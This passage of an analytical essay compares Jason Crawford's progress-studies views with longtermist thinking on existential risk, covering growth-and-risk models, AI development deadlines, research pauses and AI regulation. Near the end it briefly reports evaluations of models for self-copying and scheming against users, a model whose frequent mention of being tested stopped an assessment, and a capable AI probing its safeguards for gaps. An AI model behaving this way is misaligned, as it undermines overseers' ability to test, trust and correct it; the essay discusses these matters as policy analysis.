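| Normal | 100 years | 1% | about 26% |
| Doubled | 50 years | 1% | about 18% |
| Doubled, with less care | 50 years | 3% | about 33% |

Doubling the pace of progress makes the world safer as long as haste doesn't push the risk from each invention above about 2%. The limit is lower if waiting is less dangerous. With a yearly risk of only 0.05%, it would be about 1.25%, and a small loss of care would cancel the benefit. So someone who thinks the present is already very dangerous and new inventions add little risk has reason to hurry, but someone who thinks the main danger lies in the next few inventions has reason to take them slowly.

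### Aschenbrenner's model

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) makes the best-known formal argument for faster progress. It starts from the idea that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer. It argues that risk rises with technology at first and later falls, following an upside-down U that economists call a Kuznets curve. If that is right, humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. A commenter in Crawford's 2021 thread cited this work, and another thought it combined the ideas of progress studies and effective altruism and deserved more attention.

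The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early model tied risk to consumption, although the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology. A forum *Summary* of his paper says he still considered the model the best argument for a time of perils. The economist Philip Trammell then joined Aschenbrenner, and their 2024 version ties risk directly to technology.

In the new model, the level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction of this, x, that they do consume, and gives up the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe each year is d × Aᵅ × xᵝ, where d is a constant, so the risk rises as technology improves and falls as people give up more consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society could always reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and spending everything it gained from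 new technology on safety.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, so the planner gives up none of it for safety and the risk rises. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little and they have a more valuable future to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share for safety and the risk falls. It falls fast enough to allow a chance of surviving indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption adds less well-being than the one before.

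Faster growth helps reduce existential risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and because the prospect of a richer future gives the planner a reason to be careful sooner. Complete stagnation would leave the yearly risk above zero forever, making a catastrophe certain eventually.

With one set of plausible numbers, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years and then slowly declines, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap forward would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes the risk of only those ten years. Permanently doubling the speed of progress would have a much larger effect. Under the model's formula, it would at least halve the total future risk and raise the chance of survival to about 80% or more. This supports Crawford's complaint that longtermists should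 think about the growth rate instead of a fixed number of years gained.

In this model, a higher peak in risk makes it more valuable to get past the peak quickly. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected instead that the argument would fail if the peak were high enough, but the model's weaknesses are in its assumptions.

The model's most obviously questionable assumption is that society strikes the best balance between consumption and safety, at least by the standards of a planner who may care little about the distant future. Real governments compete, and a commenter on an early forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result.

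They also assume that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. One of their examples expresses mathematically the worry that remedies will arrive too late. In it, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. The acceleration makes eventual catastrophe certain in a world that might otherwise have survived indefinitely.

Transition risk is the other difficulty. If doubling the pace of invention exactly doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same, because people face twice the risk for half as long. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, faster progress raises the total unless people do more safety work. In the model, this takes little extra work because one safety measure is assumed to cover many experiments. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

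A revision by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) restates the result in terms of a safest speed, which is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that speed, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest speed can be finite if risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. The newsletter concluded that people escape risk by going faster, but if the safest speed is finite, going faster than that would increase risk.

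### Where safety comes from

Later work on AI clarifies what the two sides disagree about. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger systems and doing safety research. It starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, a company moving at full speed takes 18 months to get from fully automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts, and doing so carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

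Simply pausing does not help much in this model, because it adds months of state risk and only postpones the transition risk. But if the company spends the delay on safety research, everything it does afterwards becomes less dangerous. Its computing power also quadruples each year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow the same path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the risk falls from 75% to 8%.

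These figures come from the forecasters' judgement and from assumptions about safety research, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides. If a month provides little, the company would have to delay for years to get the same result. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same division of risks, also treats the choice between speed and delay as depending on the dangers and on how productive safety research is, not on anyone's preferences.

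Gan and Aschenbrenner reach different conclusions because they disagree about what produces safety. In Aschenbrenner's model safety comes from wealth, so growth brings it closer, while in Gan's it comes from research that has to be done before the dangerous step, so time spent on that research is valuable. Crawford's buffer argument fits Aschenbrenner's model. It works better for a danger that rich societies can overcome by spending money over several decades, such as pollution or many diseases, than for one that might arrive within 18 months.

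Even the link between wealth and safety gives only qualified support for growth. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), note that this link can fail when people do not coordinate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), in contrast, concludes from models of this kind, including an earlier one by the economist Charles Jones, that if people value safety more as they get richer, safety should gradually take priority over speeding up growth. In Jones's model, growth isn't harmful, but it competes with safety for the same inventors.

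### Is the car still slowing down?

In 2021, Crawford compared progress to a car losing speed. That doesn't describe AI well now, and it probably didn't then. Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. AI systems can now also do some of the research that leads to better ones. Gan had Anthropic's Claude derive and check the paper's algebra and write its simulations.

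Rapid progress in AI fits both Crawford's theory that new fields bring easy ideas and the longtermists' expectation that AI would speed up progress anyway. It does not show that older industries such as energy and transport, where Crawford found his evidence for stagnation, have recovered.

Economic growth figures may not show whether progress as a whole is accelerating. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could in principle advance many orders of magnitude faster with little change in measured growth.

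Advocates of faster progress now have to make their case field by field. Progress in AI is already fast, so the fear of stagnation gives little reason to push harder, and the danger of taking each step carelessly matters more. In energy, agriculture and most of medicine, Crawford's worry about a slowdown may still be justified. One of the commenters who put existential risk first thought progress in those fields had comparatively little effect on that risk either way.

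## What each side would do about dangerous technologies

Crawford and the longtermists often want the same projects, though not always for the same reasons. One example is far-UVC, a germ-killing ultraviolet light that could clean the air in occupied rooms. In her 2024 exchange with Crawford, Collier recalled talking with friends in EA about who might fund a study of it. Effective altruists wanted it as a defence against engineered pandemics. She guessed that progress advocates would like it because the economy loses so much work to ordinary respiratory diseases, and about two days later Crawford made the same argument in a tweet.

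Crawford told Collier that to guard against rarer disasters, he favoured monitoring wastewater for new diseases and developing tests and vaccines faster. He also favoured SecureDNA, a project of the biologist Kevin Esvelt that aims to stop people ordering the DNA of dangerous pathogens. He was grateful for technical work on AI safety, and compared METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to the laboratories that certify electrical goods.

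Both sides think people should anticipate harm instead of waiting for it. In his 2020 question session, Crawford said that people had usually waited until a technology killed someone before finding the cause and fixing it, and that this doesn't work for existential risk. Even a correct prediction may not prevent harm. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned early that bacteria would become resistant, but doctors overprescribed antibiotics for years.

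The disagreement is mostly about when to hold a technology back and who should have the power to do it.

### Safety as a part of progress

In 2022 Crawford set out what he called a preliminary sketch for a philosophy of safety. He argued that safety is a part of progress, like speed, cost, power and efficiency, though people often think of it as a brake on progress. Drug trials delay new drugs, for example, but he counts better trials as medical progress.

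Safety can still conflict with other aims. If engineers already get as much speed and safety as their technology allows, they can increase one only by reducing the other. A new invention can increase both. Crawford's example was the light bulb, which was brighter and more convenient than a gas lamp and less likely to start a fire.

But electricity at first caused more fires, because of exposed wiring and badly made appliances, as Crawford explained in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of his manifesto. In the 1890s fire insurers began paying for a testing organisation, Underwriters Laboratories. Its engineers bent and soaked wires, inspected factories and bought goods on the open market to check them. One cheap toaster was in flames within six minutes. By 1923 they had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance. Electricity made greater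 safety possible, but people had to do a lot of separate work to achieve it.

Crawford thinks societies take too many precautions against some risks and too few against others. Airport screening and ethics reviews of research seem to him far more burdensome than their benefits justify, while laboratories may be doing too little to stop pathogens escaping. He attributes this partly to which harms people notice. If regulators approve a harmful drug, the public blames them for the deaths, but hardly anyone blames them for the deaths that a drug they blocked would have prevented.

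He also argued that people have become more careful about new technology. A reader replied that this was true only of kinds of technology that had already caused trouble, such as drugs, and that nobody seemed to have tested social media much before releasing it. Self-driving cars, one of Crawford's examples, fit the reader's description, since people already knew cars could kill. Genetic engineering is better evidence for Crawford, because its inventors worried about it while it was still a laboratory experiment.

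### Narrow bans and temporary ones

Crawford accepts some bans on research, but in the 2022 essay he wrote that they should be either narrow or temporary. His example of a narrow ban was one on experiments that try to make pathogens more dangerous, which he thought had large risks and minor benefits.

His model for a temporary ban was the pause before the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. Some scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, realised that they might create dangerous pathogens. They called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. The halt lasted about eight months while they organised the conference. They sorted experiments there by level of risk and agreed on safety procedures for each level. The US National Institutes of Health then based its guidelines on their recommendations, and the research went ahead.

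One reader objected that this was too weak for a technology that seriously threatened human extinction, and saw no reason to insist that a ban on it be narrow or temporary.

But Crawford's rule allows a pause to last until scientists have worked out safety procedures, so it has no fixed end and could be permanent if they never succeed. People who want to halt advanced AI until researchers know how to control it are asking for this kind of pause, with a much harder goal than the one at Asilomar. In Gan's model of an AI company, too, a delay helps a great deal if the company spends it on safety research. Crawford would probably resist the comparison with Asilomar, since he also wrote that banning broad areas of research is not the path to safety. He could reasonably reply that the Asilomar scientists stopped only certain experiments and knew what they had to settle before resuming. His rule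 would not support a proposed AI pause that specified neither the work to stop nor the conditions for restarting it.

Asilomar also worked because a fairly small group of scientists agreed to stop. Companies racing to build AI have more to lose by stopping, and each has less reason to trust the others.

### Protection first

Differential technology development applies the longtermists' idea of "differential progress" to inventions, so that people have protection before the danger arrives. For instance, governments could build systems for spotting new outbreaks and making vaccines quickly before genetic engineering can be used to create much worse diseases.

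A questioner in the 2020 session quoted Toby Ord's argument that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that people may be able to reduce existential risk by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Crawford thought this idea was generally right and much better than slowing everything down, but he gave a different reason for it. Most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, he said, so "We want them, we just want to have them safely."

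The two reasons lead to the same projects as long as nobody can stop the dangerous technology, but to different choices if somebody can. By the reasoning in Ord's sentence, protection makes up for a failure to prevent the danger, so prevention might be better where it is possible. Crawford would still want both the technology and the protection, unless the technology offered as little benefit as he thinks those pathogen experiments do. The difference matters most for AI, because its possible benefits and harms are both very large.

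By 2024 Crawford was more critical of the idea's supporters. He told Collier that people can and should steer technology, but that he heard far more abstract advocacy than analysis of particular fields. In his view, someone has to work out which technologies will do more good than harm and which programmes will speed up the right ones. Without those details, he said, the idea quickly turns into general calls to slow, pause or halt a field, and he thought this was happening with AI.

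Collier replied that much of the work is building things. She said little of Esvelt's work is regulatory. His projects include security protocols for machines that make DNA, observatories that monitor wastewater for viruses, and germicidal light. In AI, she pointed to better safety evaluations and methods of getting useful work out of systems that might be dangerous.

Her biological examples answer the complaint well, and Crawford had already praised Esvelt's. These technologies protect people from many pathogens, including ones nobody has made yet, and give attackers little help. The AI examples are weaker as a plan for putting protection first. Researchers can prepare tests in advance but cannot fully test a model until someone has built it. A method that makes a dangerous system usable also gives companies a reason to use it.

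Collier said she had been rereading the essay in which Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and found it "kind of wild". Bostrom had thought that people might need to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, so that it could protect them from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford took this as a good example of how hard it is to predict the details that matter. Anyone who had followed Bostrom's suggestion would have hastened the technology that longtermists now fear most. Wastewater monitoring is a safer choice because it is useful even if the forecast is wrong.

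### A takeoff or a crash

Crawford has long accepted that AI could be dangerous, but he has doubted the scenario that worries many longtermists most. On the Progress Forum, the progress community's discussion site, James Babcock asked him about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too fast for anyone to react. Crawford's undated reply appears in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*. He called AI safety a real issue, and mostly a job for the people who build and deploy the technology. He could not prove that a hard takeoff wouldn't happen, but he thought that reasoning about one was highly speculative and that one seemed well beyond people's ability to predict or control.

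He thought a different catastrophe was more likely. Over years or decades, people would give AI control of financial markets, factories, power plants and vehicles. Then the systems would encounter a situation unlike anything in their training, and one failure would spread through the whole economy. He imagined a collapse that would make the Great Depression "look like a picnic" and cause trillions of dollars of damage.

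Such a crash would be a global catastrophic risk, not an existential one, and it calls for different precautions. Engineers can limit a spreading failure with backup systems, manual controls and barriers between networks, but these would help much less against an AI deliberately working around them. Crawford's reason for putting the crash first is also weak. People's inability to predict a takeoff is a reason to be unsure about it, not to think it unlikely, and his own scenario is speculative too.

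Crawford has since given the older fear of misaligned AI more weight, or at least stated it more plainly. In a digest of 20 February 2026 in *The Roots of Progress*, Crawford (2026) discussed research by the AI company Anthropic on whether powerful AI would pursue a wrong goal consistently or behave like a "hot mess". If it were a mess, its failures would look more like industrial accidents, which would fit his earlier prediction. He said that people had underrated this scenario, but he doubted that the finding would last. He wrote that AI was rapidly becoming more coherent, and that a more coherent system is better able to pursue the wrong goal. He concluded that the classic fear was no less worrying than before.

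### Tests without a gatekeeper

Crawford gave Collier his fullest list of AI policies in June 2024. He wanted companies to test models thoroughly before release, monitor them afterwards, and adopt something like responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance what safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. He also wanted to harden society against pandemics, cyberattacks and similar threats, whether or not they came from AI.

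His list of things to avoid was just as specific:

- new government agencies to regulate AI, above all any that must approve systems before release, and especially if they think their job is to make sure that systems are "proven safe";
- licences for AI chips, for the large clusters of computers that contain them, or for the training runs that produce new models;
- a worldwide tracking system to enforce such licences, which he thought would need a frightening expansion of government surveillance.

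Crawford's objection to approval agencies follows from his point that blame gives officials a reason to say no. He made a broader case against the "review-and-approval paradigm" in an earlier essay, which the Progress Forum lists on its *Safety* page.

He did not say what should happen if a company skipped the tests. Underwriters Laboratories, his favourite precedent, avoided this problem because insurers lost money when buildings burned and buyers would pay more for goods with its label. Those incentives might work for AI failures that cause ordinary damage. On a podcast by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, Crawford discussed insurance, subsidies and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws) as ways of dealing with AI risk. But this approach covers human extinction, the longtermists' main worry, least well, because an insurer could not pay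 out afterwards and has little reason to charge for the risk.

Crawford's own histories also give the law a larger role than his AI list does. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a small catalytic device that turned combustible gases into carbon dioxide and water, and warned that cars were the worst polluters. American carmakers made catalytic converters standard only in 1975, after California and federal clean-air laws required drastic cuts in emissions. Engineers first had to solve hard problems, but in Crawford's account the laws prompted the intense research that solved them. By the early 1980s, emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were 96% below 1960s levels.

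That doesn't make his position inconsistent. The clean-air laws set a limit and left companies to find a way to meet it, so officials had less power to delay a new car than an approval agency would have to delay a new AI model. But there is room between voluntary testing and the licensing he opposes for a law that requires companies to test their models and publish the results but doesn't make them wait for permission. Drug law is a harder case for him. Since 1938, American companies have had to test drugs for safety before selling them. Crawford counts the growth of drug testing as progress, though he also complains that regulators make it too hard to develop medicines.

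### Neo-Luddites and nuclear power

Collier had joked that many effective altruists are really "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists". Crawford took up the phrase when he gave his policy list. Unless they paid attention to what was happening in actual politics, he warned, they risked becoming neo-Luddites in practice, whatever they felt in their hearts. (The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s.)

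Collier largely agreed that overregulation is a danger. She called the overregulation of nuclear power in the United States a terrible policy mistake and traced it to reasonable fears of nuclear weapons and of fallout from testing them. She said that people who warn of a real risk cannot easily control how strongly others react, and that she could easily see effective altruists making that kind of mistake. She also said AI safety researchers sometimes ask themselves whether following their principles would have meant delaying the printing press or the Industrial Revolution.

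She would not defend a rival list of policies. She said that effective altruists disagree about the facts and therefore about what to do, and that she had no ideological commitment for or against any particular measure. But she thought competent regulators could be good for an industry, and gave aviation as an example. In 2022, Crawford had also praised aviation regulators for encouraging anonymous reports of safety incidents and treating people who made them more leniently. An agency that collects reports of AI failures would be closer to that model than to the one he fears, although he told Collier he would rather avoid new AI agencies.

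The nuclear comparison supports Crawford's warning, but it also shows why AI is harder to regulate well. A bomb and a power station are different objects, so a government can ban one and license the other. The same AI model might write a company's software and help someone break into it, which makes the narrow bans Crawford prefers difficult to write.

### What he has said since 2024

The 2024 list appears to be Crawford's latest full statement on AI regulation. None of the essays in his newsletter, The Roots of Progress, from April to September 2026 has a title about a pause or regulation. But he has written about AI safety several times since the list, and his general approach has not changed.

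In his manifesto chapter on what he calls solutionism, published before late April 2025, Crawford presented the testing of OpenAI's o1 model as a continuation of the work of Underwriters Laboratories. The testers checked whether the model would help with crimes, cyberattacks or weapons, whether it could copy itself to another system, and whether it would scheme against its users. Some critics find such precautions inadequate and others find them excessive. Crawford thought both could be right, if people were guarding against minor risks and missing major ones. He told scientists and engineers that safety was part of their "sacred responsibility" and that it was up to them to judge when a technology was ready. They understand the technology best, but many of them work for companies that profit from releasing it early.

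On 23 January 2026, Crawford used the history of fire to argue against looking for one perfect solution to AI risk. Cities stopped burning down because of fire engines, hydrants, alarms, electric lighting, brick walls, building codes and trained firefighters, none of which would have been enough alone. He complained that some people in AI safety dismiss any proposal that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable. He wanted them to "embrace every idea that can provide any increment of security".

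Layering safeguards works much better if they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same trick defeats all three, one in ten gets through. A capable AI might search for gaps in its safeguards, which a fire can't do. Cities also had many chances to learn from their mistakes with fire, and Londoners were able to rebuild after London burned in 1666. Crawford acknowledged that an AI disaster might be too catastrophic to learn from, but still found all-or-nothing thinking counterproductive. He is right that an imperfect safeguard is better than none, provided that nobody uses a set of imperfect safeguards to justify building something they could not otherwise justify.

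Crawford's February 2026 digest included arguments both for caution and against regulation. Under the heading "AI regulation that kills creativity", he quoted the policy writer Dean Ball's attack on a proposed New York law that would require estate agents who use AI to assess its impact every year. That law is very different from a rule about the most dangerous models, so the quotation is little evidence of whether he would accept such a rule. He also quoted, at length and without comment, Chris Painter, who works on preparing for AGI and warned, "We are not prepared." Painter argued that a company that stops alone may fall behind a less careful one, and that it is not clear this makes anyone safer unless governments step in or nearly every company stops.

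The same digest reports a problem with the first item on Crawford's 2024 list. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, tried to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for signs of misalignment. Apollo found nothing egregious, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Painter added that models were already passing nearly every question-and-answer test of dangerous abilities. The alternatives, he said, were either much rougher or much slower and more expensive.

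If testing can no longer show whether a model is safe, Crawford has to rely more on the other safeguards he supports, such as monitoring after release and a society that can withstand attacks. This is also a problem for Collier's side, because an approval agency would depend on the same tests. Two weeks later, after six weeks of building software with AI agents, Crawford wrote that AI had clearly begun to change the world, but he did not suggest slowing it down.
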